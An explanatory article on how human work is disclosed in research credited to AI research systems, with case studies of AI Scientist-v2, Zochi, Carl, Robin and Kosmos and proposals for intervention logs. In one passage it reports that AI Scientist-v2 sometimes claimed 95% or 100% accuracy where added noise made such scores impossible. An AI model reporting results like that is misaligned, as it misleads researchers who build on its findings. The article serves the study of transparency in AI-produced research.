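# Reporting human intervention in research attributed to AI

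## What does it mean to say that an AI did the research?

Reporting human intervention means recording and publishing what people did in a research project whose authors credit the result to an AI system. Companies and universities now announce proofs, experiments and whole papers that they say an AI system produced "autonomously", but people usually chose the problem, built the tools, restarted failed jobs, picked one output out of several, or corrected the text. Proposals for recording this work range from a short statement in the paper to a chronological log of what each person did.

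An AI research system is an AI system that carries out one or more stages of research and chooses its own next steps within a stage. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, likewise excludes chatbots that answer one request at a time while a person decides every next step. Most current systems connect a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, including computer code) to software that searches the literature, runs experiments on a computer and feeds the results back to the model.

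The ambition to have machines do research predates language models. Ding and colleagues trace it to the "Robot Scientist" programme in yeast genomics, whose machine Adam had discovered new scientific knowledge by 2009. Those machines logged their hypotheses and the origin of each in machine-readable form, so an outsider could audit every claim. Newer systems can do far more kinds of work, but they don't produce such a record by default.

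### The stages of a project

A research project has roughly eight stages, and a person can step in at any of them. A human touchpoint is any action by a person that can affect the reported result, from choosing the question to editing the paper.

| Stage | What the system may do | A typical human touchpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Narrow a broad topic to a problem | Naming the topic |
| Hypothesis | Propose ideas and search the literature for duplicates | Picking which idea to pursue |
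| Design | Plan experiments and measurements | Supplying starter code or a dataset |
| Execution | Write, run and debug code | Approving a step or restarting a crashed job |
| Analysis | Compute results and draw figures | Checking the code or redrawing a figure |
| Selection | Rank its own attempts and keep the best | Choosing among finished experiments or drafts |
| Writing | Draft and revise the manuscript | Correcting citations or wording |
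| Submission | Often nothing | Choosing the venue and answering reviewers |

Different authors divide the sequence into different stages. Ding and colleagues use ten and do not count selection as one of them, but they separately track whether authors disclose it. Selection has its own row above because people can do a lot of work at that stage that doesn't show in the finished paper.

### The vocabulary of reporting

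In a hypothetical example, a researcher writes a page of instructions, launches a system five times, restarts one crashed job after three hours, reads the five resulting drafts, picks the clearest one and corrects two of its citations.

Each launch is a run, one execution of the system from its starting instructions to its output. Setup covers every touchpoint before the run, including writing the instructions, building tools and framing the problem. The restart, the choice of draft and the corrections are interventions, which are touchpoints after the run has begun. An intervention log would list them in chronological order and record who did what, when, and with what effect.

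Some records cover only part of this. The selection ratio is the number of outputs reported divided by the number produced, here one in five, and it must be reported with the rule for choosing ("the clearest draft"). An edit log records the changes people made between the machine's output and the published version, here the two citations. An execution trace is the machine's record of the prompts, calls to outside tools, code, results and errors in a run. It would probably show the crash, but not why the researcher preferred the fourth draft to the second, because that reasoning took place in the researcher's head.

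An autonomy statement is a declaration in a paper of what the AI did and what people did. It differs from the AI-use disclosure that many journals ask for, in which researchers declare that they used AI tools in work they present as their own.

### Three papers at a 2025 workshop

The AI Scientist-v2 is old by the standards of the field, but it is a good case because its makers published an unusually full account of their own part in it. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built the system with academic partners, including the University of British Columbia (UBC) and the University of Oxford. In early 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and disappointments in deep learning.

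Workshops have a lower bar for acceptance than the conferences that host them. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the *Nature* article that describes the project, reports that this workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

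One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold. It reported that a technique meant to help neural networks recombine familiar pieces did not work. The team then withdrew the paper, as everyone had agreed beforehand, so the organisers never carried out the final review that normally settles acceptance. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) concedes that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper, though Lu and colleagues say the organisers thought acceptance very likely.

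The system first generates research proposals and searches a literature database to discard those too close to published work. It then writes and runs code for an experiment and builds a tree of further attempts from the result, debugging those that crash and refining those that work. This search has four rounds: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove or vary one component at a time. After each round, a language model picks the best attempt as the starting point for the next. Finally, the system writes the paper and revises it using automatic feedback on layout and figures. A full run takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

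People did a good deal of preparation. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the original technical report, explains that the team took the workshop's theme from its official website and gave it to the system as a prompt. After a first batch of ideas, they rewrote the instructions to steer the system towards applied fields such as agriculture and public health. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), the preprint version of the *Nature* article, adds that the team chose several real-world datasets by hand, including one on crop pests, because such data often need manual preparation. They also wrote a writing prompt specifically for this workshop, which named the venue, covered the paper section by section, and said that negative or inconclusive findings were valid contributions.

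People then chose among the outputs. According to the supplement, the team kept one idea, one experiment and one write-up for each paper, and two of the three papers came from the same pool of 25 ideas.

| Paper | Ideas generated | Experiments | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (passed review) | 25, shared pool | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise calibration | 25, shared pool | 6 | 7 |
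| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

Team members screened the ideas, experiments and drafts. They checked whether an idea suited the workshop and looked feasible for current models. They threw out experiments whose code failed or did not test the stated hypothesis, and they inspected the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and excess length. For the pest paper, they picked the one idea out of 136 that fitted the dataset they already had.

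Every account agrees that no person edited the code, results, figures or text of the three submitted papers. People handled the rest of the submission, including the choice of venue, the arrangements with the organisers, the ethics approval and the withdrawal.

"Fully AI-generated" fairly describes the words and figures in the paper. It leaves out the theme, the steering towards applied topics, the pest dataset, the tailored writing prompt, and the choice of one idea, one experiment and one draft for each paper.

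### Does choosing count?

Yamada and colleagues argued in their 2025 report that the human choices were "meta-selection from fully autonomous outputs", not intervention in the scientific content. They compared this to a professor who looks over many students' work and decides which paper is ready to send out. They also argued that without any filtering, the system would have produced the same three manuscripts along with many others, at a higher cost.

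Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, disagreed at the time. He told TechCrunch that the team had used human judgment to pick outputs they thought might be accepted, so the result showed what "humans plus AI" can do.

Each side has a point about a different result. If the result is the manuscript, the team is right, because choosing a text is not writing it. Guzdial is right if the result is that a paper passed peer review, since that depended on which manuscripts went to the reviewers. The team could have removed the human choice by submitting everything, but they did not want to, and they had agreed on three papers with the organisers to avoid overloading reviewers. As a result, nobody knows how the other 34 write-ups would have fared, or how much the human choice helped.

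Yamada and colleagues report in the 2026 supplement that the automated reviewer they had built, using its standard instructions for a top conference, rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold. After they recalibrated it for a workshop, it passed only the paper that the human reviewers also liked. This is mildly encouraging for selecting papers automatically, but the test covered only three papers, which people had already picked.

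The published accounts also differ on how the team made its selections. In 2025 Sakana AI wrote that the team "merely gave it the broad topic" and picked what it thought were the top three papers, considering quality and diversity. A year later Lu and colleagues listed narrower criteria: fit with the workshop, working code that matched the idea, and correct formatting. The reported number of ideas also differs, from two batches of about twenty in the 2025 report to 25 and 136 in the supplement. Readers would get a different picture of the human work depending on which document they read, even though the same team wrote all of them and was fairly open throughout.

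### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "autonomous", which can make at least three separate claims:

- Nobody intervened during the run.
- Nobody supplied the essential idea.
- Nobody chose or changed the output.

These claims do not apply equally to the AI Scientist-v2 papers. According to the 2025 report, nobody intervened within any single run, from refining the hypothesis to writing the paper. So the claim that nobody intervened during the run is true if the run is defined as starting after people pick the idea and ending before they read the draft.

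Whether people intervened during a run depends on where one run stops and the next begins. Yamada and colleagues described one manuscript per repetition of the full pipeline, with people choosing only the idea at the start and the manuscript at the end. The later numbers don't fit this description neatly. One paper had 8 experiments and 24 write-ups, and another had 16 experiments and 6 write-ups. Lu and colleagues also say that they filtered outputs by hand "at each stage". People seem to have made at least some choices between the experiment and the write-up. If a single run covers everything from idea to finished paper, those choices would be interventions in the middle of it.

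The claim about the essential idea also mostly holds, because the system proposed the hypotheses, although people supplied the theme. The claim is weakest for the pest paper, where people chose the area of application and the data before looking for an idea to match.

People chose which output to publish but didn't change it, so the claim that nobody chose or changed the output is false. A project can therefore proceed without human intervention while it runs and still owe its published result partly to human selection.

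In other projects, people reportedly intervened at different points. Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, also had papers accepted at ICLR in 2025, with "varying levels of human input" according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. By Yamada and colleagues' account, people changed Carl's output by writing the related-work sections of its papers and editing other parts. They say people steered the experiments of Zochi, a system from the company Intology, and made the final figures, which would be intervention during the run. Yamada and colleagues are competitors, and they admit that other kinds of intervention are hard to judge because neither system is openly available.

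Ding and colleagues make a similar separation in their survey. They ask, among other things, who selects the problem or the next action (initiative), who decides whether a finding is new and valid (judgment), and whether the system runs experiments without step-by-step approval (execution). They separate these because a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment. A single label such as "autonomous" does not show whether the judgment was automated too.

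These distinctions tend to disappear when the research is retold. In its 2026 summary, Sakana AI wrote of "the first fully AI-generated paper" to pass rigorous human peer review, which accurately describes how the paper was written but omits the choices people made. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) said an AI could now carry out an experiment from beginning to end "all without the assistance of humans". Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* described a paper written "without human involvement", though it also mentions that researchers supply a general topic.

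### Why readers care

Credit is the most obvious reason. The author contributions in the *Nature* article name three people who read many generated papers to select the submissions, and one who tailored the system to the workshop. The team evidently thought this work deserved credit, but the phrase "fully AI-generated" omits it.

Trust in the result matters more to anyone who wants to build on it. When the team examined the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data, which could make its results unreliable. Neither of the two reviewers whose reports the team published raised this flaw. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, found a worse problem when he and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2. Undark reports that the system sometimes reported 95% or 100% accuracy on a task where deliberately added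 noise made such scores impossible. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code behind AI-produced research. Until they do, knowing whether a person checked the code, and what they looked for, would help readers decide how far to rely on the paper.

The third reason is forecasting what AI can do unaided, where selection is most misleading. Jeff Clune, a senior member of the team, put the cost of a paper at about $140, and Scientific American compared that cost and the 15-hour running time with the semester a graduate student might need. Both figures seem to describe a single successful paper. They leave out the discarded drafts and the hours people spent reading them. The team also said it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and left the success rate for later work. Forecasters need that rate, measured on unselected papers,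 and this experiment could not provide it.

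## What do papers on AI research systems disclose about human work?

The AI Scientist-v2 team eventually published a detailed account of its choices. Ding and colleagues examined what other teams disclose by auditing the papers and public code of 24 AI research systems for their 2026 survey. Most of the papers name at least one point where a person takes part in the work. Far fewer come with the records needed to reconstruct a run. Ding and colleagues did not try to measure how much work people did.

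### How the audit worked

Ding and colleagues searched four databases of papers for work from 2023 to June 2026, using twelve groups of search terms. After removing duplicates, they had 125 candidates. They excluded 90, many of them false matches such as papers on autonomous driving, and kept 35. They coded 26 of these from the full text: 24 runnable systems, one study and one position paper. Nineteen of the systems belong to AI and machine learning. The other five come from nearby fields such as chemistry and materials science, which the team included for contrast.

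A single coder read each paper, including its appendix and any available code, and filled in seven fields:

- the research stages the system carries out by itself
- its automation level, which is a grade for how much of a task AI carries out and how much direction people give
- how the authors judged its output
- which files they released
- where people enter the process
- how anyone checked that an idea was new
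- whether the authors disclosed the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them

If a paper did not answer one of these, the coder wrote "not disclosed" instead of guessing.

| What the audit looked for | Systems (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human entry point | 21 | 88% |
| Released code | 20 | 83% |
| Released prompts | 17 | 71% |
| Disclosed attempts and selection policy | 16 | 67% |
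| Released random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| Reported how novelty was checked | 9 | 38% |

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat them. For 15 of the 24 systems, readers have neither the seeds nor a trace, so they cannot tell what happened in a particular run even if they have the code. The results are similar for the 19 AI and machine learning systems alone, 42% of which have released seeds or traces. Ding and colleagues also found no system whose authors reported independent evidence that its novelty check was reliable.

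### What the 88% counts

The 88% is closer to the share of systems that involve people somewhere than to the share of authors who are open about human involvement, although the survey's checklist presents it as the share of systems with "entry points stated". Ding and colleagues coded the other three systems as having no human entry point, because those systems run from start to finish once somebody launches them. They marked no runnable system "not disclosed" in this field. A team that reported needing no human help would therefore lower the figure.

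The coding scheme also has only a few kinds of entry: supplying a topic or seed idea, a template, or a baseline (an existing method or paper to build on), and approving individual steps. Step approval is an intervention, and the rest are setup. In the audit's full table, 12 of the 21 systems have only setup entries, and the other nine have an entry for step approval. The scheme has no category for restarting a crashed job, redrawing a figure or editing the text. The entry for AI Scientist-v2 is "topic, seed", although people also chose the idea, experiment and write-up behind each submitted paper. The audit records in a separate field that this system's selection policy was disclosed, but the field contains only a "yes" and no number.

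Listing the points where people can intervene is much less informative than counting or logging interventions. Suppose a paper states that a researcher approves each experiment before it runs. It gets the same credit whether the researcher approved all forty plans or rejected thirty and rewrote the rest. A count would distinguish these cases, at least roughly. A log would also show what the researcher changed and whether the final result depended on it.

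An execution trace might preserve some of this human work by showing where a run paused and what instructions came next. But only three of the nine systems with step approval have released seeds or traces. For the other six, readers know that people could step in during a run but have no released record of one.

Papers can also leave out the human work that goes into prompts. Ding and colleagues cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt's formatting changed a model's score by up to 76 points. People may therefore greatly affect the result as they draft and test prompts. Most teams release the final prompt, but outsiders can rarely reconstruct how the team arrived at it.

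### How far two coders agreed

A second coder independently re-coded a random sample of ten systems on the four fields that Ding and colleagues considered most subjective. The two coders agreed on 90% of cases for released files, 60% for both the novelty check and selection, and 50% for automation level.

Released files require the least interpretation, because the person classifying a paper only has to check whether it points to code. For selection, that person has to find both the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them, which may be in different parts of the paper, and then decide whether reporting only one of these is enough.

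Coding a system's automation level takes even more judgment, because the coder must consider who takes the initiative, who judges the evidence, and whether results change what the system does next. For example, the developers of ChatBattery, a materials-discovery system, made and tested its final candidate in a laboratory. Ding and colleagues graded it below the level for systems that feed results back into their next step, because the experiment confirmed the candidate at the end and didn't steer the search. Another careful reader could easily have graded it differently.

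The second coder also worked from abstracts alone, which seldom mention selection rules, so part of the disagreement probably comes from what that coder couldn't see. Abstracts seldom mention released code either, which makes the 90% surprisingly high. With only ten systems, one disagreement changes a figure by ten percentage points. Ding and colleagues sensibly treat their rates for novelty and selection as showing little more than a direction.

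The second coder did not re-code human entry points, so the 88% has no agreement figure. One would be useful, because the survey's tables differ on AI Scientist-v2. The summary table gives its human entry point as a "reduced template", while the full table gives "topic, seed".

### The checklist for reviewers

Ding and colleagues turned the audit into an eight-item checklist that lists, for each disclosure, the failure it should expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. They measured how often the 24 systems meet five of the items, but they only propose the other three and have no rates for them.

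| Disclosure | Failure it targets | Minimum evidence | Rate in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human entry points | Hidden labour | A list of the points | 88% |
| Code | A run nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 83% |
| Seeds or execution traces | A run nobody can reproduce | Files that allow a re-run | 38% |
| Novelty check | Overclaimed novelty | The method and a sampled check | 38% |
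| Attempts and selection policy | Selective reporting | The number of attempts and the rule | 67% |
| Source and strength of the baseline | A weak comparison | Where the baseline came from and how much tuning it got | Proposed only |
| Independent reviewer | Circular evaluation | An evaluator separate from the system that produced the work | Proposed only |
| Preregistered hypotheses | Biased choice of problem | A time-stamped record made in advance | Proposed only |

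The checklist is stricter about code and traces than the audit was. A repository should contain the environment, scripts and data needed to re-run the result. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released repositories run, so the share that meets their standard could be well below 83%. A trace should include a seed and a record of the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs. In the audit, they gave credit for either seeds or traces, and only two of the nine systems released both.

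The item on human work is too easy to satisfy. Authors can meet it with a one-sentence list of entry points, without saying how often people acted or what they changed. Elsewhere in the survey, Ding and colleagues ask for entry points at each stage of the research, which would at least make it harder to mention human work but leave out the editing. They class hidden labour as a plausible risk, whereas they consider failures such as invented citations and weak baselines documented. That fairly describes the evidence, but hidden labour is also difficult to document when authors are not expected to report it.

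### How the developers of four systems describe human work

The audit did not code Zochi, Carl, Robin or Kosmos, whose developers have all made prominent claims about autonomous research. The developers' accounts vary widely in how much human work they describe, and the most informative details are often far from the headline claim.

According to Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025*, Zochi was the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a top-ranked conference. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had accepted Zochi's paper on jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules). Intology says that people supplied only the general topic, "novel jailbreaking methods", and that Zochi did everything else except figures and minor formatting fixes.

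Later in the same announcement, Intology adds that staff held several rounds of internal review, verified all the results and code before submission, and wrote the replies to the conference's reviewers themselves. Intology doesn't say whether the checks led to any changes in the research. Correcting an error in the code would have been a substantial intervention. If staff found nothing to correct, reporting that would strengthen Intology's claim.

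An earlier version of Zochi's ACL paper had appeared at ICLR workshops, and Intology says Zochi improved the method and ran more experiments for ACL. In its announcement, Intology does not say who decided to develop the paper further or whether the workshop reviewers' comments were fed back into the system. Intology submitted only one paper because it "deemed this particular contribution valuable enough", so people made the choice, but the company does not say how many papers they passed over.

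Sakana AI's team had said that people steered Zochi's experiments. That criticism predates the ACL paper, and Intology describes the later system as a substantial advance on the one behind its workshop papers, so Sakana's and Intology's accounts could both be right. Outsiders would struggle to check, because the public code and technical report cover an earlier version and the full current pipeline isn't open, according to the catalogue entry *Zochi (Intology)*.

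Autoscience's account of its system, **Carl**, appears in trade-press reports. AI News reported that human reviewers give Carl "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages to avoid wasting computing power. Staff also manually handle citations and formatting, and help with models that have no API (an interface through which other software can use them). According to the report, the signals do not influence "the specifics of the research itself". This is hard to accept in full, because stopping one project and continuing another affects which results reach a paper, even if nobody touches the contents. The report does not list the stages or the number of projects people stopped.

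In April 2025, Autoscience announced that an ICLR workshop track had accepted a full-length paper by Carl. Buntz (2025) reported in *R&D World* the company's statement that the paper had needed only minor human edits to citations and formatting. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) still described the human part as "minor human edits". Neither description mentions the continue and stop signals, which may well have applied to this paper too. Undark reported "varying levels of human input" for Carl's earlier batch of four submissions, but those levels remain unexplained.

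**Robin.** The nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse built Robin to propose drug treatments and analyse the resulting experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes using the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested testing whether drugs help retinal cells engulf debris, and ranked 30 existing candidates. Researchers tested five, then ten more from a second round of suggestions. Ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, performed best.

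The abstract credits Robin with all the hypotheses, experimental plans, data analyses and data figures in the main text. The body of the paper describes a lot of human work alongside this:

- Researchers took the top five drugs from Robin's first ranking, ran every laboratory experiment, and supplied the data and a prompt for each analysis.
- Robin had suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of photoreceptors. The researchers used fluorescent beads instead, because those were available.
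- A person aligned the raw genetic sequences before Robin analysed them, and people reformatted its plots for publication.
- Experts compared pairs of Robin's ideas, and the team used their preferences to create the instructions for the language model that ranks candidates.

The claim that Robin produced "all experimental plans" is accurate for the outlines. But Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin doesn't yet write protocols precise enough to carry out, and people changed at least one important material. They also say Robin's data analysis relies heavily on prompts engineered by experts.

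The Robin paper usefully checks the system's analysis against a human one. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while the human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both show an increase, but the gap matters when judging how promising the drug is. The main text gives the human figure only in a parenthesis.

Edison Scientific, a commercial spin-out of FutureHouse, released **Kosmos** in November 2025. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset, and it analyses the data and reads papers in repeated cycles for up to 12 hours. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report seven discoveries and include a section on the scientist's role. People prepare the data beforehand and judge the findings afterwards. The contributions statement names ten people who provided, curated and pre-processed the datasets. In one case they also told Kosmos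 which statistical software packages to use, which settled much of the method in advance.

The methods section describes a more direct intervention. For a discovery about the order of events in Alzheimer's disease, the team ran Kosmos for 35 cycles and generated reports after cycles 8 and 35. They found the earlier report more cohesive, wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and used these to generate a final report that drew on all 35 cycles. People had in effect chosen the final report's storyline. Mitchener and colleagues disclose this, but their abstract, which describes a system that "automates data-driven discovery", does not mention it. The audit's coding scheme would have no obvious category for it either.

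Readers also can't tell how many runs or findings people chose from. For three of the seven discoveries, Mitchener and colleagues mention preliminary runs whose results varied with how people had prepared the data, but they don't report those results ("data not shown"). A Kosmos report contains three or four discovery narratives on average, and Mitchener and colleagues say that experts need a lot of time to find the valuable ones. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) write in the company's launch announcement, *Kosmos*, that they "often run Kosmos multiple times on the same objective", also without giving a number.

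Rodriques and Hinks call the reports "fully auditable" because each conclusion links to the code or publication behind it. These links make the machine's work easier to check, but they don't record why people preferred the report from cycle 8 or what they saw in earlier runs. Such records may become more important because users could have many more chances to intervene. At launch, scientists could not interact with Kosmos between cycles, but Edison Scientific now describes a version that users talk to.

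The table compares these accounts.

| System | Human work stated | Left vague | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zochi | Topic, figures, minor fixes, checks of results and code, replies to reviewers | Whether the checks changed anything | Number of runs and of papers passed over |
| Carl | Continue and stop signals, citations, formatting, help with models that have no API | "Varying levels of human input" | Number of signals and what they stopped |
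| Robin | Choice of drugs, change of material, laboratory work, analysis prompts, sequence alignment, plot formatting | How much experts reworked the prompts | Rule for choosing the ten drugs in the second round |
| Kosmos | Objective, data preparation, rewritten titles and summaries, validation | "Often" several runs per objective | Number of preliminary and repeat runs |

All four accounts would meet the checklist's minimum for human work, since each lists points where people were involved. Robin's list is the longest, but this is poor evidence that Robin needed the most help, because its paper covers laboratory work that the other three systems don't attempt and its developers recorded more. Carl's shorter list could mean that people did little, or that the news reports left out some of their work.

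## What counts as a human intervention, and how can it be logged?

The developers of Zochi, Carl, Robin and Kosmos all name points where people took part, but readers can't tell how often people acted or what changed as a result. An intervention log would record both.

### What goes into an entry

A useful entry has seven fields:

- the event, such as an approval or a restart
- the time
- the person's role, such as lead researcher or engineer
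- the research stage
- the content the person supplied, word for word if possible
- the reason
- the effect on the run

Software can fill in most of these automatically when people act through the system, but somebody has to write down the reason, preferably straight away. The effect often becomes clear only hours later, so somebody also has to return to the entry to record it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), which covers AI systems in general, includes the effects of interventions among the things to document, so that people can later judge whether stepping in was appropriate.

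Suppose a system spends two days testing whether filtering the training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. Four entries from its log might look like this:

| Time and role | Stage | Event and content | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:40, lead researcher | Design | Approved the plan: "Go ahead" | Plan fits the budget | Experiments began as planned |
| Mon 14:05, engineer | Execution | Restarted a crashed job with the same settings | Server ran out of memory | Job finished three hours late |
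| Tue 10:20, lead researcher | Analysis | "Did you check whether any test problems are in the training data?" | Accuracy looked too high | System removed duplicates and reran; accuracy fell from 91% to 78% |
| Tue 16:30, lead researcher | Selection | Chose the second of two finished analyses | Simpler to explain | Second analysis became the main result |

Without the effect field, the question on Tuesday morning would look like routine supervision. In fact it changed the main number in the paper.

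### Types of intervention

An approval lets the system go ahead with what it proposed. A technical repair gets a run working again without changing the scientific plan. A scientific suggestion supplies an idea, a method, a fact or a criticism. A veto stops something the system proposed, a selection picks among outputs or options, and an edit changes an output directly. Vetoes need their own label because they can steer research as much as suggestions do, for example when someone rejects every plan but one.

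These types are harder to apply than they look. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 human interventions in a project lasting several weeks, in which their system studied how molecules on the surface of a copper–zinc catalyst affect which metal sits at the surface. People were not allowed to edit files or give instructions off the record, so every intervention should be in the log. The list comprises one initial specification (setup, in the terms used here), three corrections of technical problems, one constraint on method, two changes of goal and nine approvals.

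Some of the nine approvals did much more than let the system continue. In one, people selected which research proposal to pursue. In another, they accepted results from calculations that had levelled off without meeting the strict convergence test, which was true of 29 of the 50 main calculations. In a third, they moved computing time to calculations that overturned the draft's main claim. An AI auditor had spotted the problem, so the idea wasn't human, but the approval still mattered a great deal.

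The constraint on method is an even clearer case. A person set a cutoff for excluding calculations in which the surface had changed its structure. This removed eight of the 25 comparisons, and the main finding is based on the other 17. The cutoff belongs with the scientific suggestions because it determined which data counted in this project. Fei and colleagues group it with the technical fixes, as one-time work that later projects won't have to repeat, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict future human effort.

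It is also unclear who did what in two of the logged events. Fei and colleagues write that MatHarness itself traced a fault that kept restarting a job, yet they log the fix as a human correction and elsewhere mention a "one-time human diagnosis". They also describe one change of research goal as the system's own but log it as human steering. Perhaps the system made a proposal and a person confirmed it, or the other way round. A log could prevent this confusion by recording separately who proposed an action and who decided on it.

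### Hard cases

Restarting a crashed run with the same settings is a technical repair and probably has no effect on the findings. It becomes a scientific change if the engineer also shrinks the dataset to fit the available memory. If people restart only the runs that looked promising before the crash, they are selecting results, so the log should list the crashed runs that nobody restarted.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) handles restarts well. Fujimura ran an AI research system five times and recorded every input by type. After each start, the system received only fixed messages to resume work after it hit a usage limit, and messages passing on a review by another AI. A second AI, which managed the sessions, sent these messages. A fixed message can't hint at the latest results, so readers can easily check the claim that people gave no research advice during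 the runs. A log should count such automated messages separately and state who wrote them.

**Silent monitoring.** A researcher who only watches a run doesn't change it, but if they could have stopped it, letting it continue resembles an approval. It seems best not to count monitoring as an intervention, but to note at the top of the log who was watching, when, and what they could have stopped.

**A question can give the system a hint.** "Did you check for duplicates?" is scientific help because it tells the system where to look, while "How far have you got?" is not. A sensible test is whether the question contains information or a suspicion that the system was not already acting on.

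*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that can run with different amounts of human help. In one example, the system worked without help to compare eight ways of testing a statistical model, and reported identical zeros for all of them. In a second run, people told it to check whether the methods gave different outcomes. It then found differences, and the quality score of its paper rose from 4 to 8 out of 10. People also gave guidance at other stages of the second run, so this instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

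A hint in the starting instructions is part of the setup, so it isn't counted as an intervention, but it can matter more than anything that happens later. While developing the system, Fujimura removed a restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting research on societal problems using open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems, and none matched a candidate from the previous two runs. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so it is uncertain how much effect that sentence had. Even so, a log with no interventions should include the starting instructions, or readers may credit the system with a topic that people suggested.

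### One run, three counts

Suppose people send 14 messages during the two-day arithmetic project: 6 approvals, 4 technical repairs, 3 scientific suggestions and 1 choice between results. The intervention count depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | Approvals | Repairs | Suggestions | Choice | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| Leave out approvals | – | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
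| Count only scientific content and selection | – | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All three counts are accurate, so a company could report 14 to show how closely people supervised its system, or 4 to show how little help the system needed. A count therefore means almost nothing unless the report also states the rule used to produce it.

Besides the types of intervention, the rule should state when the run begins and ends, whether automated messages count, and whether a message with three suggestions counts once or three times. *AutoResearchClaw* gives different counts for the same two modes. One of its tables lists 6 interventions for the mode with targeted help and 23 for the mode in which a person approves every stage, while the text gives 19 and 29. The table's counts match the number of stages at which people stepped in, and the text's counts may include extra pauses or repeated messages, but the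 paper doesn't explain the difference. Even with a clear rule, comparing runs of different lengths requires some kind of normalised count.

An alternative to counting interventions is to record the time humans spend. An approval after an hour of checking code and an approval after a one-second glance each count as one intervention, but a record of time would distinguish them and would also include silent monitoring. However, time is a poor guide to importance, since the question about duplicates took seconds to type and lowered the reported accuracy by 13 points.

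The most direct way to measure an intervention's effect is to remove it and run the system again. *AutoResearchClaw* comes close to this. The experiment used the same ten topics under seven arrangements, with scripted expert input at different stages:

| Human input | Stages covered | Average paper quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.03 |
| Before the experiments only | 3 | 4.28 |
| After the experiments only | 3 | 5.08 |
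| Targeted, before and after | 6 | 7.27 |
| Every stage, mostly approvals | 23 | 5.19 |

The table leaves out two intermediate arrangements. The results suggest that the number of interventions is a poor measure of their effect. They also show a problem with removing interventions one at a time, because input before the experiments seems to add little by itself but a lot when combined with input afterwards.

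Chance is another difficulty. In a separate test without human input, the developers ran each topic three times and kept the best result, which gave an average of 5.62 instead of 4.03. The two averages cover slightly different sets of topics, but chance evidently affects the scores. It might also partly explain the low score for input at every stage, which *AutoResearchClaw* attributes to approvals that "add noise without information".

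Repeated reruns would reduce the role of chance but take more computing time. The MatHarness project used about 970 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the specialised chips that run such calculations), so nobody is likely to repeat it once for each intervention. Anyone who removes a human approval for a rerun must also decide whether the system should proceed or stop at that point. Rerunning makes sense for one or two interventions that look decisive in a project that needs little computing time. For most projects, it is more practical to keep a log that labels each intervention, and to report a count with the rule used for counting.

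### The human-AI dialog report

A log of messages can be long and hard to follow. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose turning the record of a finished collaboration into a short "human-AI dialog report". They provide it as a set of instructions for an AI agent, which works as follows:

1. The researcher first chooses the audience, the style of attribution, the tone and the privacy level. The privacy level can, for example, keep ideas from a brainstorming session out of the report.
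2. The agent numbers the turns in the conversation that carry content and skips the rest.
3. It quotes the human word for word, in the original language, so that the report can be checked against the record.
4. It compiles a "correction ledger" of turns that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. It counts corrections by the human and by the AI, with a separate count for changes of language or format.
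5. It picks out inflection points, where the research changed direction. For each one it gives the decisive quotation, lists the human and AI contributions in two columns, and notes what the AI could have done better.
6. It states its coding rule and gives both possible counts for borderline items, which the researcher then confirms.

In the 14-message example, the three suggestions and the choice would probably go in the ledger, and most approvals would not. The four repairs are borderline, so the report might give two counts of human corrections, 4 without the repairs and 8 with them. It would also count cases that an intervention log can miss, where the system corrected the researcher, for instance by pointing out that a proposed statistical test didn't suit the data.

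Eigner and colleagues deliberately do not report an overall "AI share". A conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and a final decision to accept the result cannot be measured in a common unit, so any percentage would depend on arbitrary weights.

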